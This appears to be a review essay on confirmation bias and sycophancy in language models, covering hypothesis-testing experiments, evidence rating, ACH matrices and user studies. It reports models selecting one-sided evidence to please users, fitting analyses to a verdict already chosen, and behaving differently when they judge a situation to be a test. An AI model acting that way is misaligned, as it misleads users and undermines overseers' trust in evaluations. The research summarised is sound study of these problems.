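A classic psychology experiment shows how to test a hypothesis well. In 1960, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and had them try to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes and learns almost nothing. If she tries 1, 2, 3, which breaks her guess, she also gets a yes and learns that her guess was too narrow.

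In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had 11 models play a version of this game with various rules. If they ran a model both with and without extended reasoning (writing out its thinking before answering), they counted it as two. Each model played 80 games of up to 45 turns and stated its current guess before every test, so the researchers could tell whether the test fit the guess or contradicted it.

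Between 58 and 88 percent of each model's tests fit its own guess about the rule. Models that ran more tests that didn't fit their guess generally found the rule more often. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most successful, solving 73 percent of its games, and about 60 percent of its tests fit its guess.

With extended reasoning switched on, the largest Qwen3 model solved 41 percent of its games instead of 33 percent, but its testing became more one-sided. The share of its tests aimed at disproving its guess fell from about 33 percent to 12 percent. A model can evidently get better at inferring the rule from its results while getting worse at choosing what to test.

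The researchers tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people:

- "Think in opposites" tells the model to take one property of its last set of numbers and reverse it. After an increasing set, for example, it might try a decreasing one.
- The "dual goal" prompt asks for two rules, one called DAX and the other, MED, covering everything that DAX excludes. The model hears "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no, so every answer is information about a rule it is looking for.

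Among the six models with extended reasoning, the two prompts raised the average success rate from 42 percent to 56. Among the five without it, the prompt to think in opposites raised the average from 19 percent to 25, but the dual-goal prompt lowered it to 13, perhaps because handling two rules at once was too much for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro already succeeded 73 percent of the time and improved only to 78 percent with either prompt.

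Choosing a test that fits a guess isn't always a sign of bias, because such a test can refute the guess if the hidden rule is narrower. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, for which guess-breaking tests are more useful. The models they tested are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may no longer hold. Asking for a specific kind of contrary test probably still works better than leaving the choice to the model. In the shop owner's case, collecting more complaints about prices would be a fitting test. Placing an order on her own site would be a guess-breaking one, because the checkout should work if the rival's prices explain the whole fall.

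Training can also teach a model to keep the habit without a prompt. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model on its own tests from games in which it had been told to think in opposites. They then gave it competition mathematics problems, told it when an answer was wrong and let it try again up to five times. It eventually solved 60 percent of one set of problems, compared with 33 percent for the original model. A larger model improved so little that the gain could have been due to chance.

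That willingness to start over matters because several steps of ACH require the analyst to revise the matrix. Jhaveri and colleagues note that a model told its answer is wrong may repeat its original reasoning and reach the same answer. Asking a model to check its own matrix may therefore be a poor substitute for having someone else check it.

### Rating the evidence

Models avoid confirmation bias better when someone gives them the evidence. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on 220 short scenarios written with psychologists, varying the wording and detail to get more than 2.8 million answers. Each scenario offered answers that the researchers had classed as biased or unbiased. Averaged over eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 percent for a very small Qwen2.5 model.

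Confirmation bias was among the rarest biases, appearing in about 12 percent of answers on average and under 1 percent for GPT-4.1. This doesn't contradict the number game results, because models, like people, can avoid one form of confirmation bias and still show another. A typical scenario describes symptoms that suggest flu and a doctor who mentions strep throat, so the question already contains both explanations. In the number game, the model had to think of the contrary case itself.

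Anchoring was more common, at about 37 percent of answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, about 19 percent, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each had a rate of about 21 percent. This matters for a matrix because a user's request often contains a number. If the shop owner writes that she is 80 percent sure, that figure may pull the model's estimate toward it, apart from any tendency to agree with her.

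The worst result, about 53 percent, was for what Knipper and colleagues call representativeness bias, or judging probability by resemblance to a stereotype. A flaw in the test may partly explain this result. One question describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in a dress shirt, and asks which is the therapist. The researchers count "the one in the dress shirt" as biased because either person could be the therapist. But electricians are much more likely than therapists to wear overalls to work, so by Bayes' rule the answer marked as biased is the more probable one. The error would be too much confidence in that answer, which a multiple-choice question can't detect.

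More detail in the prompt reduced most biases, though not reliably. It hardly affected anchoring, and it increased the tendency to explain behavior by someone's character instead of their circumstances. The researchers suggest, among other things, explicitly asking for an accurate estimate and avoiding leading wording.

More capable models don't necessarily give steadier ratings either. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports that, among 14 leading models, those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure toward a particular conclusion. Someone who chooses a model for its accuracy scores may therefore get one whose ratings depend more on how the request is framed.

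The order in which a model sees items can also affect its judgment. Zhong and colleagues guarded against this by having their judge compare each pair of answers twice, with the positions swapped, and averaging the two decisions. An ACH tool could likewise rate each row twice, with the hypotheses in opposite orders, and flag any cell where the ratings differ.

### Combining the ratings

An ordinary program can combine the ratings without error, because this step is only arithmetic. Given the shop owner's guesses, it returns 4.5 to 1 in favor of a checkout fault every time. A program can also make a model's probabilities sum to 1. But correct arithmetic doesn't show whether the model's likelihood ratios are any good, which remains uncertain.

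Checking a model's probability estimates requires questions whose outcomes can be known. *sat llm hypotheses*, a page on a personal wiki, cites work by Kadavath and by Tian as evidence that models have usable information about their own uncertainty and that the right prompt can bring it out. That work mostly used factual questions with known answers. A model that is well calibrated on capital cities may still be overconfident about why a company's orders fell in February. The fairest test would resemble forecasting tournaments, where models and skilled people would give probabilities for the same future events and each would receive a Brier score. The events must be in the future because a model's training data may cover past ones.

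Running a model several times and averaging its answers is cheap, but it helps less than averaging the answers of different people. If the errors of any two runs have correlation ρ, averaging *n* runs leaves this fraction of the original error variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

Averaging ten runs would leave a tenth of the error variance of a single run if their errors were independent (ρ = 0). With a correlation of 0.8, it would leave 82 percent, so the typical error would shrink by only about 9 percent. Runs of the same model on the same evidence are likely to share many errors.

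For the same reason, agreement between different pipelines can mislead. *Analytica* (2026) describes a system in which one part gathers evidence and another combines it. Versions with the same evidence-gathering part tended to agree on their final predictions, as the developers expected. The best-performing versions also agreed with each other, which the developers took as a likely sign that these versions were approaching a more objectively correct analysis. They may be right, but versions that share evidence can also agree on a mistake.

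### Whether the matrix produces the verdict

In the tribe experiment, 9 of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached conclusions that didn't match their own matrices. A model could instead settle on an answer first and then fill in a matrix to suit it. The matrix and the conclusion would match, and a reader couldn't tell from the page that the answer came first.

The *sat llm hypotheses* notes say the first question to answer about SATs and language models is how well the models carry out the steps. According to the notes, Roberts found that a model asked for ACH in a single prompt writes a complete story and then forces the evidence to fit. Neither his slides nor the summary of his post describes a test that shows it, so the claim remains a plausible suspicion.

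The experiments offer only indirect evidence. Models in Zhong and colleagues' study sometimes left promising ideas out of their final answers, so the written analysis didn't fully determine the result. Jhaveri and colleagues found that the guess a model announced in the number game was generally the one it was using, but a short statement of a guess is much simpler than a matrix with 24 cells.

A more direct check is to change a decisive cell in the table and ask for the verdict again. In the shop owner's calculation, failed payments were nine times as probable if the checkout page was broken. If she changes that ratio to 1, the odds go from 4.5 to 1 in favor of a fault to 2 to 1 in favor of her rival's prices. If the model still gives the checkout page as the cause, it isn't using the table. Passing this check wouldn't prove that the ratings were unbiased, because the model could have chosen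 the original 9 to fit an answer it had already reached. Rating each item in a separate request that doesn't include a draft verdict makes that less likely. Roberts's pipeline does this only in part, because it asks for evidence "for" or "against" a hypothesis, which largely determines the direction of each score before the scoring begins.

Older systems avoided the problem by calculating the verdict. *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, 2019) describes assistants that rate each item's credibility and relevance and take the lower of the two as its force. They then balance the strongest item favoring a claim against the strongest item opposing it. The ratings determine the result, so anyone can trace it. But the rule can still be a poor one, because it gives two independent reports of equal strength no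 more weight than one, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply their likelihood ratios.

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent research system in which a model marks whether each item of evidence supports or attacks each of several rival claims. The user can override any mark, and the model's proposed changes to the argument take effect only when the user accepts them. Four professionals from consulting, product development, law and immunology tried the system. They pointed out that an item's role in an argument is separate from how much weight it deserves, which depends on things like its source and age. The study examined how people worked with the system and did not measure whether their conclusions were right.

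### Strengths and weaknesses by step

The newest models may perform better than this table suggests. The tests of contrary evidence and of ratings used models from 2025 or earlier, and the comparison of hypotheses used models from the first half of 2026.

| Step | What models do well | What they do badly |
|---|---|---|
| List hypotheses | Propose varied explanations that judges rate highly | Sometimes drop good ideas before the final list, which may also omit the true cause |
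| Gather evidence | Extract many of the relevant facts from files | Invent or overlook items, and list findings as assumptions |
| Look for contrary evidence | Choose better tests when told to try an opposite case, especially with extended reasoning | Mostly test cases that fit their guess when left alone |
| Rate evidence | Weigh two explanations fairly when the question presents both | Stay too close to figures in the prompt, and change conclusions under pressure |
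| Combine ratings | Supply numbers that a program can combine exactly | Repeat the same errors from one run to the next |
| Revise | Correct more of their wrong answers after suitable training | May repeat their original reasoning after a wrong answer |
| Reach a verdict | Give reasons that a person can check against the matrix | May fit the matrix to the verdict, which the page alone can't reveal |

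## How a model's agreement strengthens its user's bias

Many of the tests in which models handled evidence well did not include a user with an opinion, though most real conversations do. The shop owner, for example, said in her request which answer she favored.

### How the user's view gets into the analysis

The wording of a question can be enough to make a chatbot agree with its user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot whether movies are getting longer "or is it just me". The answer is likely to be yes, as it is if the person asks whether movies are getting shorter. The paper cites research that found the same problem with search engines. People often type "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits" instead of "caffeine health effects", get results to match, and don't notice that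 the query was one-sided.

Users can also sway a model by stating an opinion outright. Batista and Griffiths cite an earlier test of seven model families, in which a sentence such as "I believe the answer is X" led the models to agree with a wrong answer 64 percent of the time on average. In *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, Sun and Kok (2024) added a biased remark to the end of questions with two possible answers. Accuracy fell for all four models they tested, including GPT-4, the most capable.

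A user can sway a model by pushing back after it has answered. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), an article from a podcast network, describes a study by researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M. The chatbots in the study rejected an absurd claim, such as that the Earth is flat, when a user first made it, but could repeat it after the user had insisted for a few turns.

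Stored memory is the hardest route to notice. A chatbot that keeps notes on past conversations can bring an old opinion into a new question that the user has worded neutrally. If the shop owner complained about her rival in January, the complaint may affect an answer she gets in February, even if she doesn't mention him again. The experiments described below did not test this, but Mikah Sargent, who tested ChatGPT for the podcast, guarded against it by running each test in a temporary chat that couldn't use his saved memories or custom instructions.

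### Why training can reward agreement

Developers train chatbots partly by having people compare or rate answers, then making the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, even though nobody asked for that and the raters may not know they have this preference.

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean essay on why people choose agreeable chatbots, cites two pieces of evidence for this explanation: a 2023 Anthropic study and OpenAI's analysis of a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025 for being too sycophantic. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

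Batista and Griffiths list other possible causes. A model may treat a stated hypothesis as a request to verify it. It may also favor examples that fit the user's story because it learned to continue text plausibly. Or the user's opinion may override what the model learned in training. These causes could all operate at once, and nobody has yet separated them. A clearer instruction should help most if the model has misread the request, and less if training has made it tend to agree.

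### Flattery, giving way and selecting evidence

Some forms of sycophancy are harder for a user to notice than others. A chatbot can flatter the shop owner by praising her instinct for business. It can give way by correctly suggesting a checkout fault, then dropping the idea because she says she is sure the prices are the problem. It can also select evidence by listing five customers who complained about prices and leaving out the failed payments. All five complaints may be real, so she could check every statement in the answer and find nothing wrong.

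Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, show that these behaviors don't always occur together. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation. They instructed one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement ("objective"), gave one no special instruction ("baseline"), and instructed the other two to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

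A single sycophancy score would hide most of the differences among the baseline and the two sycophantic versions. The sycophantic versions validated users equally often, in about 94 percent of replies to personal questions, but the strong version accepted the user's assumptions without question in 72 percent of replies and the mild version in 59 percent. The difference was far larger on a test of truthfulness in which a simulated user kept arguing for another answer. By the end, the mild version was right on 45 percent of questions and the strong version on 9 percent. The baseline was the most easily influenced of the three when it judged people's work. In 95 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties, it gave more positive feedback if the user had said "I really like" the piece.

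### True examples that carry no information

Batista and Griffiths treat an assistant's selection of examples as a sampling problem. They ask what happens when the assistant samples from what the user's hypothesis predicts instead of from the world.

Suppose the shop owner has asked every customer who stopped buying in February why they left, and the chatbot can read the replies. If her hypothesis is true, all of these customers left because of prices and said so in their replies. If the rival hypothesis is true, only half of them did. She considers the two hypotheses equally probable and asks the chatbot for five replies, all of which give prices as the reason.

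If the chatbot picked the replies at random, each had a probability of 1 under her hypothesis and ½ under the rival one, a likelihood ratio of 2. Five of them multiply the odds by:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

Her even odds become 32 to 1, or about 97 percent. If she had started at 80 percent, she would now be above 99.

But suppose the chatbot searched the replies for complaints about prices because that was her theory. If there are at least five such complaints under either hypothesis, the probability that it shows her five is 1 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and she should still be at 50 percent. These are the same genuine replies as before, and the only difference is how the chatbot chose them.

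The search also removed her chance of being corrected. If the rival hypothesis were true, five replies picked at random would all blame prices only one time in 32. The other 31 times, she would see at least one customer who left for another reason, which would refute her theory.

She can protect herself to some extent by doubting the chatbot. If she thinks there is an even chance that it only looks for support, the probability of five price complaints under the rival hypothesis is:

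½ × 1 + ½ × 1/32 ≈ 0.52

The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.9, and she should end up 66 percent confident instead of 97. Asking for more examples would hardly help, because with this much doubt about the source, no number of confirming replies can move the odds beyond 2 to 1.

Batista and Griffiths generalize this to any set of hypotheses. A user who has seen some initial data d₀ states a hypothesis h\*, receives an example d₁, and updates her belief in each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

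P(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ P(d₁ | h) × P(h | d₀)

If the examples come from the world, her belief settles over time on the hypothesis that predicts the world best. If the assistant draws them from P(d | h\*), and users state each hypothesis as often as they believe it, the average belief after an example equals the average belief before it:

E[P(h | d₀, d₁)] = P(h | d₀)

To see why, suppose 100 shop owners each start out 50 percent confident that prices explain every customer's departure, rather than half of them. Fifty owners tell the chatbot that prices explain every departure, and each gets a price complaint, which raises their confidence to 67 percent. The other 50 say that prices explain half the departures, so the chatbot gives 25 of them a price complaint and 25 a reply with another reason. The first 25 also move to 67 percent, while the others drop to zero. The average across all 100 is still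 50 percent (75 × 67 percent + 25 × 0, divided by 100). The result is the same whichever hypothesis is true, because the truth didn't affect which replies the chatbot chose.

So the group learns nothing on average, while an owner who keeps stating the same hypothesis grows more certain of it. She doesn't need to be biased for this to happen. The owners in the model reason perfectly, except that they assume the examples are a fair sample. Later experiments differ mainly on whether real users make that assumption.

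### The number-rule experiment

To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths adapted Peter Wason's number game so that a chatbot, GPT-5.1, rather than the player, supplied the sets of numbers. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had three rounds to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each round they stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be correct from 0 to 100, and then received another set that followed the actual rule.

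The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that chose sets of three numbers in different ways. If someone guessed that the rule was "increases by 2", a chatbot that confirmed guesses might show 8, 10, 12, while one that contradicted them might show 2, 8, 14.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
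| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| By default, with no instruction on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth chatbot, which had instructions to praise people's thinking but none about examples, led 11.8 percent of its users to the rule.

The default chatbot had about the same effect as one explicitly told to confirm the user's guess. Its users became slightly more confident, and only about one in 17 found the rule. Users who saw random examples found it five times as often. Their confidence also fell sharply, which was appropriate because most people's guesses were wrong.

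The difference in how many people found the rule with the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance. About 16 percent of people who saw random examples dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Even if all the dropouts had failed to find the rule, the success rate with random examples would still have been roughly a quarter.

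A bigger limitation is that the choice of rule favored the predicted result. The rule was broader than most people's guesses, and examples that fit a guess are least informative when that is the case. The game was also abstract and had no stakes, and no group played without a chatbot. The experiment therefore shows that the way a chatbot picks examples can keep people from discovering the rule, but not whether they would be better off without the chatbot.

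### Advice on decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a group without a chatbot, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing savings between a safe account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

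The ordinary chatbot was slanted toward the user's view. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favored the user's leaning than one that opposed it, and 62 percent of the arguments it raised were on the user's side. If users took its arguments at face value, people who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent predicted this outcome.

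After people talked to the less sycophantic chatbot, the two sides were 0.22 standard deviations closer together, a reduction of about a fifth of the gap between people who decided alone. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot, which gave 77 percent of its arguments for the user's side, did not bring the two sides closer, but it did not push them further apart than they would have been without any chat.

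So slant does matter, but at its usual level the useful information in the advice outweighed it. More than a third of the ordinary chatbot's arguments opposed the user's leaning, so unlike the assistant in the sampling model, it did not filter out all contrary evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people expect a chatbot to favor their views and adjust for this. If a user knows that the chatbot normally makes plans sound ten points better than they are, she can subtract ten points. She is misled only if the chatbot is more slanted than she expects. Consistent with this, people who used AI less than once a week converged less than regular users.

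That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, since regular users may differ in other ways. Most of the tasks had no correct answer, so for those the experiment shows only that people's choices changed, not whether convergence improved them. People may also give up a leaning about a savings account more easily than a theory they have held for weeks.

### Advice on personal disputes

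People have more at stake in their own disputes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two preregistered experiments on disputes, with 1,604 participants in total. Their 2026 version in *Science* added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined being someone in a dispute from an online forum, whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong. They read an AI reply that supported either the person's actions or the forum's judgment. In the live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The added experiment, with 801 people, repeated the imagined disputes but told some participants that a human had written the reply.

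| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" (7-point scale) | Willingness to repair the relationship (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI label | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences between people who received sycophantic replies and people who received critical ones. The effects were smaller but still substantial for real conflicts, where people who received sycophantic replies had 25 percent more conviction and were 10 percent less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received sycophantic ones.

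These experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show how much of the difference came from support making people more convinced and how much from criticism making them less convinced. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more justified. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm to judgment because outsiders had at least given a verdict on them.

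These results fit the convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found. Both teams found that people hold on to their initial view more firmly when a chatbot agrees with them more. Only Conlon and Schwardmann compared using an ordinary chatbot with using none, and their questions were less personal.

The findings from the disputes cast some doubt on the idea that users correct for slant. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Many also described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Users may know that advice comes from an AI without realizing that it is slanted, in which case they can't correct for it.

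The style of the agreement seems to matter less than its content. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to make amends. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than agreement in general did, and that flattery was the weakest predictor. Removing compliments from a chatbot's answers may therefore do little to reduce its users' bias.

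### How much agreement users want

Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version lower than the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The sycophantic versions scored about the same as the baseline.

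People changed their opinion ratings in about 37 percent of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They lost confidence in 14 percent of discussions with the objective version and 4 percent with the baseline, though this difference was borderline significant after correcting for multiple tests. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. Those who used the objective version added more words than those with the mildly sycophantic one, but the final emails were about equally good. People liked the objective assistant less and got no clear benefit from it in these tasks.

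The system prompts changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it disagreed, so people may have disliked the tone rather than the disagreement. If so, a more tactful version might keep the accuracy and lose less approval.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. But in the dispute experiments, where the alternative was a chatbot that took the other side, people rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic chatbot again.

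These results suggest that users penalize an assistant for agreeing less than a normal chatbot does but don't reward it for agreeing more. Lee describes an experiment by Hall and Hart that fits this pattern. When 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot, the default version appealed to them about as much as one designed to validate them. Competition for users may therefore keep sycophancy near its present level instead of steadily increasing it, but it would still discourage companies from reducing sycophancy.

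### How sycophantic current models are

Findings on sycophancy depend on which behavior a test measures. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. The University of Cincinnati also says AI companies have made substantial changes since its researchers tested how models respond to repeated pushback.

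Models have improved less in how they select evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and others in use in September 2026. Each message described a task and the user's leaning, and each task appeared once with each leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, and this slant had shown no significant trend since 2024. Models may have become better at resisting false claims while remaining just as one-sided in which true things they mention.

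Any such test may also miss how a model behaves with real users. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a more recent model. In 43 percent of the audit conversations, the model's internal activity suggested that it regarded the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model look better or worse. Conlon and Schwardmann checked for a similar problem by removing the sentence that told their chatbot it was in a research study. The share of supporting arguments barely changed, from 64 to 62 percent, but they used older models.

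### What reduces it

A plain instruction can have a large effect. Naveed and Fain's objective prompt told the model to judge claims on their merits and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The table compares the same model with and without this instruction.

| Measure | Baseline | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user's stated view on survey questions about language research (50% would be neutral) | 71.7% | 54.8% |
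| Accepted the user's assumptions without question | 50.5% | 20.3% |
| Told both sides of the same dispute that they were not at fault | 24.6% | 19.4% |
| Correct after repeated pressure to change the answer | 59.6% | 81.9% |
| Correct on general knowledge questions without pressure | 54.3% | 53.0% |

The instruction did the most to reduce unquestioned assumptions and the least to reduce replies that told both sides of a dispute what they wanted to hear. Lee also mentions a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to simply agree cut the number of replies endorsing delusions by 74 percent.

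Some other remedies look less promising. Labeling a reply as AI-written did not reduce its influence in the dispute experiments. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently reduce their slant either. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings of the three models Conlon and Schwardmann tested, the share of supporting arguments differed by only a few percentage points, in no consistent direction.

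A user can also keep her opinion out of the request. The shop owner could ask what might explain a 20 percent fall in orders without mentioning her rival. If the chatbot already knows her theory, she could start a new chat with memory turned off and claim to be fairly sure the checkout page is at fault. Arguments for a theory that appear only when she favors it are probably a response to her opinion, while those that appear in both chats are less likely to be.

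The number game suggests an even more direct remedy, which is to choose evidence without reference to the hypothesis. The owner could ask for ten replies picked at random, or have the chatbot sort all the replies by reason and count each group. A count would show her whether prices explain every departure or only half, which she couldn't learn from five examples chosen because the customers left over prices.

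### When agreement is right

An assistant can also disagree too readily. Anthropic reports that as Claude Sonnet 5 became less sycophantic, it gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. If a chatbot would raise five objections to any plan, its five objections to the shop owner's plan have a likelihood ratio of 1, as do the five examples from a chatbot that always finds support.

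Universal claims, the kind Popper had in mind, are one important exception. If the owner believes that every customer left because of prices, one genuine reply of "I couldn't pay" proves her wrong, even if the chatbot searched for it. A one-sided search for counterexamples can therefore be more useful than a one-sided search for support. But if she believes only that prices were the main cause, a few such replies would exist whether or not she was right, and a chatbot that showed her only those would mislead her in the opposite direction.

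Tests of sycophancy can miss excessive stubbornness. In Naveed and Fain's test of pressure, the simulated user always argued for an incorrect or alternative answer, so the test would not have penalized a model that never changed its mind. With a real user, such a model would also ignore good corrections. Batista and Griffiths cite work that defines sycophancy more carefully, as moving further toward the user's belief than Bayes' rule would justify.

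By that definition, some agreement is correct, because a user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose the owner must decide whether prices or a checkout fault is the cause, and she is right in 80 percent of such cases. Her opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. A model that had given the two causes equal probability should raise the probability of the cause she picks to 80 percent, and would be less accurate if it didn't.

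Even this justified agreement can mislead her. If she treats the model's 80 percent as a second, independent opinion, she will count her own judgment twice and reach odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent. She can avoid this by getting the model's estimate before she gives her own.

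## What people do when an AI disagrees with them

An assistant that disagrees with its user can correct her mistaken beliefs, but it can also talk her out of correct ones. Researchers have to count both kinds of change before they can say that disagreement helped.

### When a challenge raises accuracy

Suppose a share *p* of users start with the right answer. After the AI challenges them, a share *g* of the users who were wrong switch to the right answer, and a share *h* of those who were right switch to a wrong one. The group's accuracy changes by:

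(1 − p)g − ph

Accuracy therefore rises only if:

g / h > p / (1 − p)

Suppose 60 of 100 users are right before an AI challenges their answers. If the challenge changes the minds of 30 percent of all users, 12 of the 40 wrong users switch to the right answer, but 18 of the 60 right users switch away from it, and accuracy falls to 54 percent. If it changes the minds of 30 percent of the wrong users and only 10 percent of the right ones, 12 users switch to the right answer and 6 switch away from it, and accuracy rises to 66 percent. To raise accuracy in this group, the challenge has to be more than 1.5 times as likely to change a wrong user's mind as a right user's. In a group that starts out 90 percent right, it has to be more than nine times as likely, so a challenge that makes novices more accurate can make experts less accurate.

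A gap between *g* and *h* can arise because users are good at telling sound objections from weak ones, or because the AI objects mainly to wrong answers. A devil's advocate objects to everything, so the user has to judge alone which objections are sound. A model that gives its own opinion does some of that filtering for her. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a question has two possible answers and a model is right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the user is. It will contradict 30 of the 40 wrong users and 15 of the 60 right ones. If half of the people it contradicts switch, accuracy rises from 60 to 67.5 percent, even though the users did not distinguish good objections from bad ones.

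In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave sample questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training. Participants answered each question, read an analysis by one of eight models and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 percent to 57.5 percent.

| | Wrong at first, then right (*g*) | Right at first, then wrong (*h*) | *g* / *h* |
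|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer was right | 36.4% | 5.6% | 6.5 |
| Model's answer was wrong | 17.4% | 10.3% | 1.7 |

With 45.7 percent of people right at the start, the break-even ratio is only 0.84. Even the analyses with a wrong answer probably did more good than harm, provided that about the same share of people started out right on those questions. One possible reason is that an analysis can reach the wrong conclusion and still mention a fact the reader had overlooked. People may also have corrected themselves just because they got a second try. No group answered twice without an AI, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

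A group that was more accurate at the start would have gained much less. If 80 percent had started with the right answer and people had switched at the same rates, correct analyses would have raised accuracy by about 3 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 5. Since the models were right 65 percent of the time, the two effects would almost have canceled out. Real experts might switch less readily than these participants, which would also change the result.

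The results also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's analysis led no participant to change a right answer to a wrong one, while a small open model's analysis did so in 6.6 percent of cases. All eight models are now old, and participants saw the analysis whether or not it contradicted them, so these figures are only a rough guide to how people would respond to an AI that deliberately challenged them.

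### Giving way when the AI is wrong

Accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong is called overreliance, and it can happen even when the AI says nothing false. One participant in the medical experiment had correctly answered a question about a patient with earwax who reported hearing well, but switched to a wrong answer after the analysis mentioned that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng, Chan and colleagues also classified the reasons people gave for changing their minds. In 58.9 percent of the cases they classified, the person had deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source. Deferring would often have been sensible, since most of the models were more accurate than the participants.

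People also defer to advice that has no connection with the truth. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each one, they picked one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and then heard a recommendation from what seemed to be an AI symptom checker. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance so that half would agree with whatever the participant chose and half would contradict it.

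Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of the cases where the voice contradicted them and in 1.2 percent of those where it agreed. Whether the voice sounded human or like a machine made no detectable difference.

The researchers did not mark any diagnosis as correct, so they couldn't measure accuracy. But a switching rate that high would be harmful if people abandoned right answers as readily as wrong ones. With three options, a wrong user who switches may only move to the other wrong answer. If 60 percent of people started out right, and 45.7 percent of both the right and wrong groups switched at random to one of the other two diagnoses, accuracy would fall to about 42 percent.

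Participants' confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement but fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. This difference isn't quite the sign of confirmation bias that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues take it to be, because many of the second ratings were for a different diagnosis. They reason that an even-handed person should lose about as much confidence from disagreement as she gains from agreement. But suppose someone is 60 percent sure of one of two answers and hears from an adviser who is right 75 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, agreement should make her 82 percent sure. Contradiction should leave her 33 percent sure of her old answer, so she should switch and be 67 percent sure of the new one. Her confidence in her final answer therefore rises in both cases without any error on her part.

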